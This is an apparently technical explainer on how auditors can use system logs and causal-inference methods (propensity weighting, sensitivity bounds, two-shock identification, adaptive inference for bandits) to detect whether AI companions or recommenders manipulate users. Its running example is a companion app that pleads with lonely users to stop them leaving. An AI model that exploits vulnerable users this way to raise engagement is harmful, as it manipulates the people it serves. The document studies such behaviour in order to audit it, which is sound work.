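According to *Does Characterization of Phenotypic Heterogeneity Provide Mechanistic Insights* (2026), subgroup differences in heart-failure trials with no overall effect typically fail to replicate, even if the researchers planned the comparison. An auditor who finds almost no average effect but a striking one in a small group should therefore check it against a later month's log before accusing anyone, even if the auditor named the group in advance.

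### The privacy cost

Testing whether an app exploits lonely people apparently requires knowing which users are lonely. If the company hasn't already classified its users, the auditor would have to infer who is lonely from private conversations, which those users never agreed to. The resulting uplift model would be even more sensitive, because it identifies the kinds of people who are easiest to influence. A company that obtained the model could use it to choose which users to target.

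The targeting statistic avoids much of this. An auditor can calculate it from only the app's reply, the propensity and whether the user stayed, and so can learn whether the app concentrates on easily moved users without seeing a conversation or a profile. Only a clearly positive result would justify asking which traits those users share. For that step, the auditor could start with labels the company already uses, work on the company's servers, publish averages for large groups only, and delete the individual scores. Even the three fields need some protection. In this app, anyone who knows the rule can infer from a plea with a propensity of 0.8 that its recipient is lonely, so the auditor should receive the records without names.

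## When the system adapts to the user

The targeting test doesn't need user profiles because the propensity already summarizes whatever information the app had about a user when it chose its reply. Few human decision-makers could supply their propensities. Doctors act partly on how a patient looks and what the patient tells them, and Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, point out that medical records typically omit such information. Software can act only on its inputs, and a company can save all of them.

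### When the log is complete

As in the original example, a system's choices can't confound the auditor's estimates if the log contains the whole context and every propensity, even if the system tailors its actions closely to each user. A user may stay because they had a terrible day, but if the app received no sign of that, it can't have pleaded more because of it. If the app did receive a sign, such as a run of curt messages, that sign is part of the context, and the auditor can adjust for it.

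The estimate depends mainly on the propensities. Suppose the company deletes the loneliness field from the invented log but keeps the propensities. Every reply keeps the same weight, so the estimated effect is still 11 points.

Context, like propensity, is best recorded when the system makes each decision, because a profile exported months later may have changed. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (2016) describes a service that logs each decision immediately and adds the outcome afterwards. Many systems do not keep such complete records. Namkoong and colleagues note that even automated policies at technology firms depend on unlogged features, and that complicated software often introduces further confounding.

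A complete log also doesn't solve the problem that users adapt to the system. Someone who dislikes the pleas may learn to close the app without saying goodbye, and so disappear from a log of goodbyes. They might start saying goodbye again if the pleas stopped. Vo and colleagues show how to estimate such reactions in one setting, where a bank records applicants' details before advising them how to improve their chances. For a companion app, the equivalent would be a record of how each user behaved before the first plea.

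### When a field is missing

Now suppose the company deletes both the loneliness field and the propensities. The auditor has to estimate the propensities from what remains. The app pleaded at 4,400 of 10,000 goodbyes, so the best available estimate is 0.44 for everyone:

always plead: 2,100 ÷ 0.44 ÷ 10,000 = 47.7%

never plead: 800 ÷ 0.56 ÷ 10,000 = 14.3%

Because every plea gets the same weight, the difference is still 33 points, as in the naive comparison. A doubly robust estimator would do no better, because its outcome model also lacks the loneliness field.

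The auditor would not catch this error with the usual diagnostics. The mean of the incorrect weights is 1, as it should be. Their effective sample size for always pleading is 4,400, compared with 2,857 for the correct weights, so the wrong estimate looks more reliable.

Researchers who evaluate recommenders often face this problem. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021) identifies the deployed recommender as the confounder, because it is hard to tell whether a click reflects the user's taste or what the system chose to show. Jeunen and London (2023), in *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding*, ask whether it is still possible to reliably pick the best of several policies in that situation. In the extreme case, the estimated effect has the wrong sign, as in the kidney stone example.

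### How strong would a hidden factor have to be?

An auditor who suspects a missing field can calculate how much it would have to matter to overturn the conclusion. Statisticians call this *sensitivity analysis*. A common version, the marginal sensitivity model, dates from a 2006 paper by the statistician Zhiqiang Tan. It compares two sets of odds. Write e(x) for the probability of a plea as estimated from the log, and e(x, u) for the true probability, which also depends on a hidden factor u. The model assumes that the odds differ by a factor of at most Γ:

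1/Γ ≤ [e(x) ÷ (1 − e(x))] ÷ [e(x, u) ÷ (1 − e(x, u))] ≤ Γ

If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. In the example, the estimated odds of a plea are 0.44 ÷ 0.56, or 0.79. The true odds are 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4, for lonely users and 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25, for the others. These differ from the estimate by factors of 5.1 and 3.1, so the model allows for both only if Γ is at least 5.1.

For a given Γ, the auditor can work out the smallest and largest effects compatible with the log. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, give formulas for limits that are "sharp", meaning that no narrower ones would be valid. With a yes-or-no outcome they become simple. Of the users who received a plea, 47.7% stayed. Those who received a neutral goodbye might have stayed less often after a plea, but at no less than 47.7% ÷ Γ. Similarly, the users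 who received a plea might have stayed more often after a neutral goodbye than the 14.3% in the neutral group, but at no more than 14.3% × Γ. In the example, for Γ up to 6:

lowest effect = (0.44 × 47.7% + 0.56 × 47.7% ÷ Γ) − (0.56 × 14.3% + 0.44 × 14.3% × Γ)

| Γ | Lowest effect of pleading | Highest effect of pleading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +33 points | +33 points |
| 1.5 | +21 | +45 |
| 2 | +14 | +51 |
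| 3 | +3 | +57 |
| 3.3 | 0 | +58 |
| 5.1 | −14 | +62 |
| No limit | −31 | +69 |

The auditor can conclude that pleading keeps users only if the missing field changes the odds by a factor of less than about 3.3. Namkoong and colleagues call such a threshold the *design sensitivity* of an analysis. Loneliness changes the odds by a factor of up to 5.1, so the auditor cannot rule out that pleading has no effect or drives users away.

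That may be too cautious. The limits assume the worst case, a hidden factor that perfectly predicts who would stay, and loneliness is a much weaker predictor. The range includes the true effect of 11 points once Γ reaches 2.2. *An average-case sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* (2022) reports a similar criticism, that a single unusual kind of user can determine Γ, and proposes limiting the average amount of confounding instead. Still, the caution has some basis, because the population described earlier, in which the plea has no effect, fits the totals with exactly these propensities.

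Choosing Γ is difficult. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) leaves the choice to policymakers' prior beliefs, and Namkoong and colleagues recommend asking experts, such as the doctors who made the decisions. An auditor of software may be able to do better by using the code to limit Γ. If the code keeps the probability of a plea between 0.2 and 0.8, then Γ cannot exceed 5.1 in this log, whatever the missing field was. If it kept the probability between 0.3 and 0.6, Γ could not exceed 1.9, and the same totals would show that pleading keeps users.

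Without access to the code, the auditor could remove a logged field and see how much the estimated odds change. If removing subscription status changes them by a factor of 1.5, a hidden field would have to matter much more than subscription status to reach 3.3. This is only a rough guide, since a company that wanted to hide something might leave out the most important field.

Ignoring a weak hidden factor may do little harm. Hess and colleagues simulated choosing a policy from confounded data and scored each choice by its advantage over a random policy. When the hidden factor changed the odds by a factor of 2, ordinary weighting scored 1.31 and their worst-case method scored 1.12. At a factor of 6, ordinary weighting scored 0.09 and the worst-case method scored 0.89, although in this case they had set the method's Γ to the true value.

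### Small biases over many goodbyes

A hidden factor that barely affects an estimate for one goodbye can badly bias an estimate over thirty. Namkoong and colleagues illustrate this with a case in which the actions have no effect, which can be adapted to a companion app. Suppose half the users are deeply attached to the app and will still be using it next month, the other half will have left by then, and nothing the app says changes either outcome. The app pleads at 55% of goodbyes from attached users and 45% of goodbyes from the others, and the log doesn't record attachment.

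After one goodbye, 55% of the users who received a plea will still be there next month, compared with 45% of those who did not, a false effect of 10 points. After ten goodbyes, the share is 88% among users who received a plea every time and 12% among those who received only neutral goodbyes. After thirty, the shares are 99.8% and 0.2%. Even with unlimited data, the auditor would conclude that constant pleading almost entirely determines who stays, when it makes no difference.

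Sensitivity analysis has to allow for such errors, so its limits widen just as fast. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that if hidden confounding can affect every decision, the limits become uninformative for any realistic Γ after more than a handful of periods. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends the same restriction on the odds to interactions with no fixed end. The survey describes results of this kind that rely on the hidden factor being "memoryless", but attachment to a companion is not memoryless because it lasts from one day to the next.

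Hidden confounding is less of a problem if it affects only one decision. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, Namkoong and colleagues let unrecorded illnesses influence whether doctors gave antibiotics at the start, but not any later decisions. Their method could still tell which of two policies was better until Γ reached 5.6, whereas a simpler bound failed at 1.75. A companion app might fit this pattern if it used a sign-up questionnaire to choose its initial personality and then discarded the answers. If it kept using them, its response to every goodbye would be confounded.

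### Systems that leave nothing to chance

If an app pleads with every lonely user and nobody else, the true odds of a plea are infinite for lonely users and zero for everyone else, so no finite Γ is large enough to bound the difference. Restoring the missing field would remove the confounding, but the lack of overlap would remain.

Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* that large companies often avoid randomising because they have so many items that showing random ones would be inefficient and risky. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) calls actions that a system never takes "blind spots".

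There are several ways to recover some information, each of which needs variation from somewhere other than the system's own random choices.

If a system uses a cut-off to choose its replies, auditors can use that cut-off to estimate a reply's effect. Suppose an app gives each user a loneliness score and sends a plea if the score is above 0.7. Users who score 0.69 and 0.71 are nearly alike but receive different replies, so comparing them gives an estimate of the plea's effect. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) builds an estimator on this principle. When a system chooses actions without any randomness, the estimator uses only people near the boundary between two actions. The loneliest users are far from that boundary, and a plea may affect them differently.

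The same paper describes an older approach that treats a succession of different policies as one random policy. If last month's version had a cut-off of 0.8 and this month's has 0.6, users who score 0.7 got one reply last month and the other this month. The approach works only if the users and their circumstances haven't changed in the meantime. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* draws on logs from other domains for the missing variation. For a companion app, these might come from a country where the app follows a different rule, if users there respond similarly.

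Tanaka and colleagues instead use the unpredictability of clicks. A platform may always show a given user the same list of videos, but the user might click any of them. Their estimator weights each logged click by how likely the user is to click the item under the new policy, divided by how likely they are to click it under the deployed one. These click probabilities replace the probabilities of showing the item. In one of their examples, the click probability is 0.2 under the deployed policy and 0.48 under the new one, so each logged click on the item gets a weight of 2.4. The method requires a good estimate of the click probabilities, and it assumes that what happens after a click depends only on the item clicked, not on the rest of the list. It doesn't work for a companion app that gives one reply at a time, because the user can't click on replies the app didn't send.

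An auditor could also drop the users who have no comparison, but *DOLCE* (2025) points out that this usually changes the population the estimate describes. If the app pleads with every lonely user, lonely users have no comparison, and dropping them removes the people the audit is about.

### How a feedback loop conceals influence

Over time, a deterministic system creates a further problem, because the user's past behaviour shapes what the system does and the system then shapes the user's behaviour. Let x(t) be the minutes that someone spends watching conspiracy videos in week t, and let u(t) be the minutes of such videos that a platform recommends that week. Suppose that viewing depends partly on habit and partly on recommendations, and that the platform sets its recommendations in proportion to viewing:

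x(t) = a·x(t−1) + b·u(t−1) + noise

u(t) = c·x(t)

The auditor wants to know b, the effect of a recommended minute on the next week's viewing. Putting the second equation into the first gives:

x(t) = (a + b·c)·x(t−1) + noise

An auditor can determine c from the log, because it contains both the viewing and the recommendations. But a and b affect the log only through the sum a + bc, so the auditor can't determine them separately. Suppose c is 1 and viewing each week averages 0.9 times the previous week's. This could be because a = 0.9 and b = 0, so that habit explains everything and the platform has no influence, or because a = 0.5 and b = 0.4. In both cases, a user who watches 100 minutes this week will watch 90 next week on average. If the platform stopped recommending these videos, the first user would still average 90 minutes next week, and the second would average 50. Neither the auditor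 nor the company could tell these cases apart from the log, however much more data they had from the same platform.

### Shocks that separate habit from influence

Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, show that this dead end is not inevitable, even if the platform never randomises. They had auditors in mind who cannot run experiments on a platform. Their model is more general than the one above:

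x(t) = f(x(t−1)) + g(u(t−1)) + ξ(t)

u(t) = h(x(t)) + r(u(t−1))

Here x can include many measurements, such as minutes in each video category and the platform's revenue, and u can include recommendations in many categories. The functions f, g, h and r can be nonlinear. The term ξ(t) is a *consumption shock*, a change in viewing that neither past viewing nor the platform caused. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a rise in the price of Bitcoin that leads people to watch cryptocurrency videos. They aim to estimate the "steerability of consumption", which is the difference in average x(t) between setting u(t−1) to one value and setting it to another.

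The important addition is r, which makes recommendations also depend on earlier recommendations. Suppose the platform adjusts gradually, so that u(t) = 0.5·x(t) + 0.5·u(t−1). Two users both watch 100 minutes this week, but last week the platform recommended 80 minutes to the first and 20 to the second. This week it recommends 90 minutes and 60. If recommendations have no effect, both users should watch the same amount next week on average. If a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, the first will watch 86 minutes and the second 74. Dividing this 12-minute difference by the 30-minute difference in recommendations gives 0.4, which is b.

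Under the two-shock theorem, such comparisons are available for every value of x and u, and the effect is identifiable, if shocks occur in two consecutive weeks just before the outcome and the platform is "responsive". The auditor needs only each user's viewing and recommendations in one week and viewing in the next. The earlier shock changes viewing and therefore recommendations, and because the platform adjusts gradually, that change persists into the following week. The later shock separately changes that week's viewing. Together, the shocks produce every combination of viewing and recommendations. With only one shock, viewing may completely determine recommendations, as in the feedback loop above.

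The 2023 paper describes two shocks as both necessary and sufficient. Its revised version, Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), proves necessity only for some systems. The sufficiency result, which matters more for an audit, is unchanged.

*Responsiveness* requires that changes in viewing can carry over into later recommendations of every kind. Formally, for every constant k, the function r(h(x) + k) must be smooth, be able to produce every possible value of u, and have a matrix of derivatives of full rank. The simple loop fails this test because its recommendations do not depend on earlier ones, so r is zero. Cheng and colleagues show that a recommender can pass if each update moves its weights only part of the way towards what the user last clicked. An auditor with access to the code can check this condition, which is an advantage over assumptions about users.

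The assumptions about shocks are harder to check. The general theorem requires shocks that can move consumption to any value, including negative ones, but minutes of viewing can't be negative. If all the relationships are linear, a weaker kind of shock is enough, and the auditor can use one shock instead of two by observing each user for longer. The theorem also assumes that users' histories are independent. A jump in the Bitcoin price affects everyone at once, so the auditor can't treat each user's reaction to it as an independent shock.

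### Two regressions and a test on avocados

For the straight-line case, Cheng and colleagues propose a *two-stage regression*. It follows users from a first week before which there was neither viewing nor recommendation:

1. Use the first week to estimate how recommendations depend on viewing in the same week, which gives c. Use the first and second weeks to estimate how viewing depends on the previous week's viewing, which gives a + bc.
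2. In the second week, calculate how far each user's recommendations exceed c times that week's viewing. In the third week, calculate how far viewing exceeds (a + bc) times the previous week's.
3. Regress the second excess on the first. The slope is b.

In the numerical example, c is 0.5 and a + bc is 0.7. The first user received 90 minutes of recommendations when viewing alone would predict 50, an excess of 40, and then watched 86 minutes when 70 would be expected, an excess of 16. For the second user, the excesses are 10 and 4. The ratio of the second excess to the first is 0.4 for both users. If the platform hardly used its earlier recommendations, the first excess would be close to zero for everyone, and estimating b precisely would require a very large log.

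Cheng and colleagues tested the short-memory assumption on avocado data from the Southeast and Great Lakes regions of the United States from 2015 to 2018. They treated price as the platform's action and sales as consumption. They classified prices and sales as high or low, then estimated the effect of price while adjusting for sales in one or more earlier periods.

| Earlier periods adjusted for | Log sales at a high price | Log sales at a low price | Sales histories with no high price to compare |
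|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.95 | 15.11 | 0 of 2 |
| 3 | 14.96 | 15.11 | 0 of 8 |
| 5 | No estimate | 15.10 | 5 of 31 |
| 7 | No estimate | No estimate | 36 of 89 |
| 9 | No estimate | No estimate | 73 of 145 |

Adjusting for one period implies that sales are about 17% higher at the low price, and adjusting for three hardly changes the estimate. With five or more, some sales histories never occurred together with a high price, so overlap fails. The researchers conclude that the short-memory assumption reduces overlap problems and still describes reality well.

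The first conclusion is convincing, but the second goes further than the test supports. Nobody knows the true effect of avocado prices in these data, and agreement between one period and three shows only that sales two and three periods back add little. Avocado prices also vary for reasons unrelated to what shoppers recently bought, such as the harvest, so a recommender that reacts only to its user is a harder case.

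### Are these dynamics credible?

The model assumes that only the latest period matters directly, and that the system's influence simply adds to the user's existing behaviour.

To support the first assumption, Cheng and colleagues argue that platforms retrain their models daily or even hourly, so recent data largely determine the models' behaviour. But a model that is retrained often may still use old data from a user's history. Their better argument is that an auditor can include lasting habits in x, for example as the share of past clicks in each category. This is reasonable for a recommender if the auditor measures behaviour coarsely, such as by weekly minutes per category.

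Their 2024 simulation of a recommender also suggests that a short-memory method, which adjusts for fewer past periods than actually affect the user, can be useful. The simulated user gave an item one extra star if its topic had appeared in the last three recommendations. Adjusting for only one past period gave an estimated average rating of 4.74 for one topic, close to the true value of about 4.76. Adjusting for the correct three periods gave no estimate, because 751 rounds did not cover every combination. In another test, with 256 simulated histories, Cheng and colleagues made older events matter as well. With eight or more variables, the short-memory method still beat one that adjusted for the whole history, as long as the neglected influences were no stronger than the modelled ones. But the short-memory method can beat a method that has too little data and still not be accurate enough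 for an audit.

The second assumption, *separability*, is that an action has the same effect on every user, whatever their state. This is harder to accept in an audit for manipulation, because it rules out the possibility that a system exploits people who are easy to influence. It fails for the companion app, where a plea affects lonely users more than others. The two-stage regression depends on separability. An alternative is to compare users with the same recent behaviour who received different actions, and average the differences. Cheng and colleagues analysed their simulated recommender this way. This method allows effects to vary, but it needs enough data on every combination of behaviour and action.

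Neither assumption is credible for conversations with a chatbot that has memory. In October, a companion may bring up a divorce that the user mentioned in March, so x would have to include everything in its memory, and hardly any two users would then have similar values of x. The shocks are not independent either. Someone who becomes depressed may use the app more for months, and the chatbot may respond to the depression throughout, so the auditor could mistake the effect of the depression for the effect of the chatbot. The theorem also requires actions that vary continuously, as minutes of recommended videos roughly do, but the choice between a plea and a neutral goodbye is discrete.

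An auditor can partly test the short-memory assumption. If it is true, viewing two weeks ago should not help predict next week's viewing once the auditor knows this week's viewing and recommendations. If it does help, the model is wrong. A recommender that passes this test is a reasonable candidate for the method, with the result reported as a secondary estimate. For a companion app, the auditor would do better to apply the method to something simpler than conversation, such as whether the number of notifications the app sends each week increases the time people spend on it.

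## When the system learns from the same data

The methods so far assume that the system's policy stays fixed, so that the companion app pleads with lonely users at 80% of goodbyes from the first entry in the log to the last. But many systems change their policy as they learn from users' responses. If pleas seem to keep more people from leaving in the first week, the system pleads more often in the second. Its later actions then depend partly on chance results earlier in the same log. This can make ordinary averages and confidence intervals wrong, even if the log is complete and personalisation causes no confounding.

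Systems that learn in this way often use a *bandit algorithm*, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. The algorithm repeatedly chooses among several options, records each outcome, and shifts towards whichever option seems to work best.

### Two identical options

*Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with T decisions and two options whose outcomes follow the same normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. In the first half, the algorithm picks each option with probability 50%. In the second half, it picks the option with the higher average so far 90% of the time.

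At the end, the average outcome for either option tends to be below its true value of zero. An option that did well by chance in the first half gets a lot of new data, which pulls its average back toward zero. An option that did badly by chance gets little new data, so its average stays low.

The size of this bias is easy to work out. Each option gets about T/4 decisions in the first half, so its first-half average has a standard error of 2/√T. The higher of two such averages is too high by 2/√(πT), or 1.13/√T, on average, and the lower is too low by the same amount. The winner then gets another 0.45T decisions, so its first-half results make up 0.25 ÷ 0.70 = 36% of its data. The loser gets only 0.05T more, so its share is 0.25 ÷ 0.30 = 83%. An option wins half the time, which gives:

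average error = ½ × (0.36 × 1.13 − 0.83 × 1.13) ÷ √T = −0.27 ÷ √T

For a reply that keeps 22% of users, tested over 10,000 goodbyes, the bias is about 0.1 percentage points, far smaller than the companion app's 7-point effect. Collecting more data shrinks the bias and the standard error at the same rate, so the bias stays at about 18% of the standard error. It therefore matters mainly for effects that are barely distinguishable from zero.

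In this example the two options have the same bias, so it cancels when the auditor subtracts one average from the other, but this doesn't always happen. Hadad and colleagues also simulated an algorithm that updated after every decision and chose among three options of slightly different value. It usually tried the worst option for a while and then dropped it. This left the worst option's average too low and the best option's average nearly right, which exaggerated the difference between them. Similarly, an app that drops neutral goodbyes after an unlucky run may leave a log in which pleading looks more effective than it is.

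### Adaptive weighting

Propensity weighting removes the bias. In the two-stage example, every first-half outcome gets a weight of 2. A second-half outcome gets a weight of 1.1 if the option won and 10 if it lost. The first half then contributes half of the estimate in either case, so good and bad luck cancel out.

However, the precision of the estimate now depends on luck. If an option loses, the second half of its estimate comes from a few outcomes with a weight of 10, and that half has three times the standard error it would have had if the option had won. Over many repetitions, the estimates are a mixture of a narrow distribution and a wide one, so extreme values are more common than under the normal curve that confidence intervals usually assume. The difference is small in this example, but it can be severe if the algorithm lets an option's probability fall towards zero and the weights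 keep growing.

Hadad and colleagues propose giving each decision a further weight, h, which may depend only on what happened before that decision:

estimate = Σ (h × score) ÷ Σ h

The score is the quantity that a doubly robust estimator averages. A simple choice for h is √(e/T), where e is the propensity of the option being evaluated. This makes every decision contribute about equally to the variance, however the algorithm behaved. If the outcome model predicts zero for everyone, this choice amounts to weighting each recorded outcome by 1/√e instead of 1/e, so an outcome with a propensity of 10% gets a weight of 3.2 rather than 10. The table compares the three methods in the two-stage example.

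| Method | Influence of first half if option wins | Influence of first half if option loses | Average error × √T | Root-mean-square error × √T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 36% | 83% | −0.27 | 1.54 |
| Propensity weighting | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1.94 |
| Adaptive weighting | 43% | 69% | −0.15 | 1.62 |

The adaptively weighted estimate is still slightly too low on average. But in large samples, its error divided by its estimated standard error follows a normal curve centred on zero, so the usual confidence interval is valid. The ordinary average has the smallest typical error here, as it often did in Hadad and colleagues' simulations. An auditor who wants only a best guess could use it, but adaptive weighting is better for defending a margin of error.

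The method requires known propensities that are always above zero. They may shrink over time, but not too fast. The total variance must be predictable, which the choice of h ensures, and no small set of decisions may dominate it. Either the outcome model must become accurate as data accumulate or the propensities must stabilize. Each decision must also concern a new, independent draw from an unchanging population. That is doubtful for a companion app whose users return every evening.

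Weighting cannot make up for missing data on an option that the system stopped trying. If an app gives lonely users 50 neutral goodbyes and then stops using that reply, the log may grow to a billion entries and still contain only 50 observations of it. Guaranteeing every reply a small probability would prevent this.

The original method also doesn't account for context, so it doesn't suit an app that treats lonely users differently. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a 2021 extension that lets the known propensities depend on context. *Adaptive Inference for Functionals of M-Estimands* (Leiner, Bibaut and colleagues, 2026) provides confidence intervals for a wider class of quantities.

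### UCB1 and other bandit algorithms

Some bandit algorithms never randomise. A standard one, UCB1, calculates an index for each option and picks the option with the highest:

index = average outcome so far + √(2 log t ÷ n)

Here t is the number of the current decision and n is how often the algorithm has tried the option. The second term is large for options with few tries, so the algorithm keeps returning to them. The past fully determines each choice, so the propensities are all 0 or 1 and corrections based on them do not apply.

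*Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (Wang, Chen and Lu, 2026) calculates the bias of ordinary averages under UCB1 and similar algorithms. Relative to the standard error, the bias shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(log T), so the ratio after a thousand decisions would halve only after a trillion. The bias is largest for options that tie for best, because the algorithm keeps switching between them in response to chance differences in their results. If there is a single best option, the bias in its average is negligible. For clearly inferior options, the small number of observations is a bigger problem than the bias.

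The practical consequences are modest. In an example with three tied options and 1,000 decisions, a test of whether one option falls below a stated benchmark gives a false alarm 6.8% of the time instead of the intended 5%. With 10,000 decisions, the rate is still 6.6%. A test of whether the option exceeds the benchmark gives false alarms less often than intended, and in a two-sided test the errors nearly cancel. An ordinary two-sided interval for a UCB1 system will therefore usually be close to correct. Wang and colleagues also give a correction for one-sided tests, but it assumes normally distributed outcomes and requires knowing how many options tie for best.

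*Statistical Inference under Adaptive Sampling with LinUCB* (Fan, Tan and Wei, 2025) explains that ordinary methods can work if an algorithm is *stable*, meaning that the rate at which it picks each option settles to a predictable value. UCB algorithms are stable. Standard Thompson sampling, which picks each option with the probability that it is the best given the data so far, is not. If two replies are equally effective, it may use mostly one of them in one run and mostly the other in the next.

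Even a stable algorithm can make learning slow. Fan and colleagues studied LinUCB, which predicts outcomes from the features of each option. In a simplified setting, they proved that its estimates follow a normal curve but their error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of decisions. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as much data instead of the usual four.

### One algorithm learning from everyone

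A company can run a separate algorithm for each user or a single one that learns from all of them. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) explains that the second approach, called *pooling*, makes early decisions less noisy. But if one user's reaction on Monday changes the chance that another hears a plea on Tuesday, their records are no longer independent.

Suppose a company tries two replies on its first 1,000 users and gives the apparent winner to the next million. The reply all those later users get depends on the same early result, which could easily have gone the other way. Margins of error calculated by resampling users don't account for this shared dependence, because resampling treats each user's record as independent.

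Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2022) prove in *Statistical Inference After Adaptive Sampling for Longitudinal Data* that the standard formula can underestimate the variance in such cases. Their correction adds a term for how much the estimate would move if the algorithm had learned a slightly different policy. They tested it on simulated users who each received 50 decisions. Past treatments had a cumulative effect on these users, which neither the algorithm nor the analysis took into account. The table shows how often a 95% confidence interval contained the true value with 500 users.

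| Cumulative effect of past treatments | Algorithm's response to what it learned | Standard formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Gradual | 93.3% | 95.5% |
| Weak | Sharp | 73.1% | 95.7% |
| Strong | Gradual | 85.8% | 94.7% |
| Strong | Sharp | 45.9% | 95.3% |

Adding users did not help the standard formula. In the hardest case, its intervals contained the right answer 54.9% of the time with 50 users and less often with 500. The standard and corrected formulas agree in large samples if the analysis correctly models how outcomes depend on treatment. The correction therefore matters most when earlier treatments have lasting effects that the analysis leaves out. Repeated pleas may have such effects.

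The correction requires that every option keep a minimum probability of being chosen, that these probabilities change smoothly as the algorithm learns, and that the learned policy settle as the number of users grows. An *epsilon-greedy* algorithm, which usually picks the option that currently looks best and occasionally picks at random, fails the smoothness condition because its probabilities jump whenever a different option takes the lead. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* warns that when such an algorithm pools data and relies on a wrong model of its users, its policy may never settle, however many users it has.

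### Rerunning the algorithm

A regulator may want to know the effect of the learning algorithm itself, such as how many more people stay with an app that learns how to answer goodbyes than with one that is always neutral. The log contains only one run of the algorithm, and a second run on the same population might have gone differently. Praharaj, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference*, published a method in June 2026 for estimating the average result over all possible runs:

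1. Use the log to estimate the distribution of outcomes for each option.
2. Run the algorithm from the beginning many times on outcomes drawn from those distributions, and average the results.
3. Work out how much that average would change if the estimates in step 1 were slightly different, and use this to calculate the confidence interval.

The auditor has to be able to run the algorithm but doesn't need to see how it works, so a company could provide it as a sealed program. The same simulation can compare the algorithm with a fixed policy. The propensities of the system that produced the log must be known, and that system must have explored every option enough. In tests with 500 simulated decisions per run, Praharaj and colleagues found that their 90% intervals were reliable, while standard off-policy evaluation methods often gave intervals that were too narrow.

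Simulation can also test a proposed value for a single option, even if the algorithm never randomises. In *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments*, Cho, Bibaut and Kallus (2025) assume that the option has a particular value, such as keeping 22% of users. They simulate the whole experiment many times and reject that value if the option's average in the real log would be unusual among the simulated ones. The simulation also needs values for the other options, and using plain estimates can give the wrong error rate because small errors in them change how often the algorithm picks each option. Cho and colleagues therefore deliberately set these values somewhat too high.

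Both methods assume a short list of options and no context. They could work for an algorithm that chooses among five notification texts, but not for open conversation, where simulated users are too unreliable.

### Models that change in releases

The weights of a deployed chat assistant usually change when the company releases a new version, not after each chat. The assistant may adapt during a conversation, but that is personalisation under a fixed policy. The system learns from all users when the company trains the next version.

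*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes this process for social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The developers refined their models over 15 generations, partly using data from real users, and trained reward models to predict engagement. Between July 2024 and April 2025, they compared new models with a baseline in seven-day randomised tests. Seven of the eight newly deployed models increased engagement, with gains of up to 19.4% in engagement depth.

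Each release's policy is fixed before its log begins, so an auditor can analyse each release separately with ordinary off-policy evaluation, using that release's propensities, without adaptive weighting. But overlap may get worse from one release to the next. If the companion app learned to plead with lonely users 95% of the time instead of 80%, each neutral goodbye to a lonely user would need a weight of 20 instead of 5.

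The auditor should not estimate a release's effect from the test that led the company to choose it. If two candidates are equally engaging, the winner's test result is too high by 0.56 standard errors on average. With eight equally engaging candidates, it is too high by 1.4. The most impressive results in *CharacterFlywheel* may be somewhat inflated for this reason. Data collected after the choice do not have this problem, unless the company withdraws releases that start badly. If it withdraws a release after two unlucky days, most of that release's log comes from those days and the estimated effect is too low, as it is for the losing option in the two-stage example.

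A product that uses a frozen language model may also have other components that keep learning. For example, a bandit algorithm might choose when to send notifications, which greeting to use or which model answers. These components can learn every hour, so the corrections for adaptive sampling and pooling apply to them even if the chatbot's weights have not changed for months.

Auditors can use millions of conversations to measure precisely what one release does, and can sometimes treat a release as a natural experiment. Determining whether training on engagement makes an app more manipulative over time is much harder, because fifteen generations that each build on the last are only one run of the training process. Estimating the average effect of this training would require several independent runs or comparable products from other companies.

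To choose the right correction, an auditor needs to know when each component changed, including any withdrawn releases, and which version made each decision. They also need the assignment algorithm, either as code or as a program they can run, because UCB1 and Thompson sampling call for different methods. They also need to know which signals the company used for training, because early luck biases an outcome's average only to the extent that the outcome is correlated with those signals. If the app learns from minutes of use, the auditor should expect the most bias in minutes and closely related measures, and less in a loosely related outcome such as sleep.

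## Beliefs and preferences the logs do not record

Manipulation mainly concerns changes in what people believe and want, but logs record what they do. An auditor might get a rough idea of a user's sleep from the times of their messages, but no field in the log shows whether the user has come to believe that an AI companion suffers when left alone, or to prefer its company to that of friends. The auditor has to infer these beliefs and preferences from behaviour or measure them in some other way.

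### Clicks depend on the menu

Inferring a preference from behaviour requires an assumption about how people choose. Suppose a news app shows ten items, two of them political, to a user who has no preference and clicks one at random. Political items get 20% of the clicks. If the app starts showing five political items, they get 50%, although the user's preferences have not changed. An analyst who saw only the clicks, and assumed that the menu still held two political items, would conclude that each was now w times as attractive as any other item:

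2w ÷ (2w + 8) = 50%

This gives w = 4, so the analyst would report a fourfold rise in the user's preference for politics.

Recording the menu prevents this error but not all similar ones. Suppose the menu still holds two political items, but the app moves one to the top. The user clicks the top item half the time and otherwise picks at random from all ten. Political clicks rise to 60%, and the same formula gives w = 6. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) confirms that uneven exposure, or uneven competition between displayed items, can affect the preferences such models infer.

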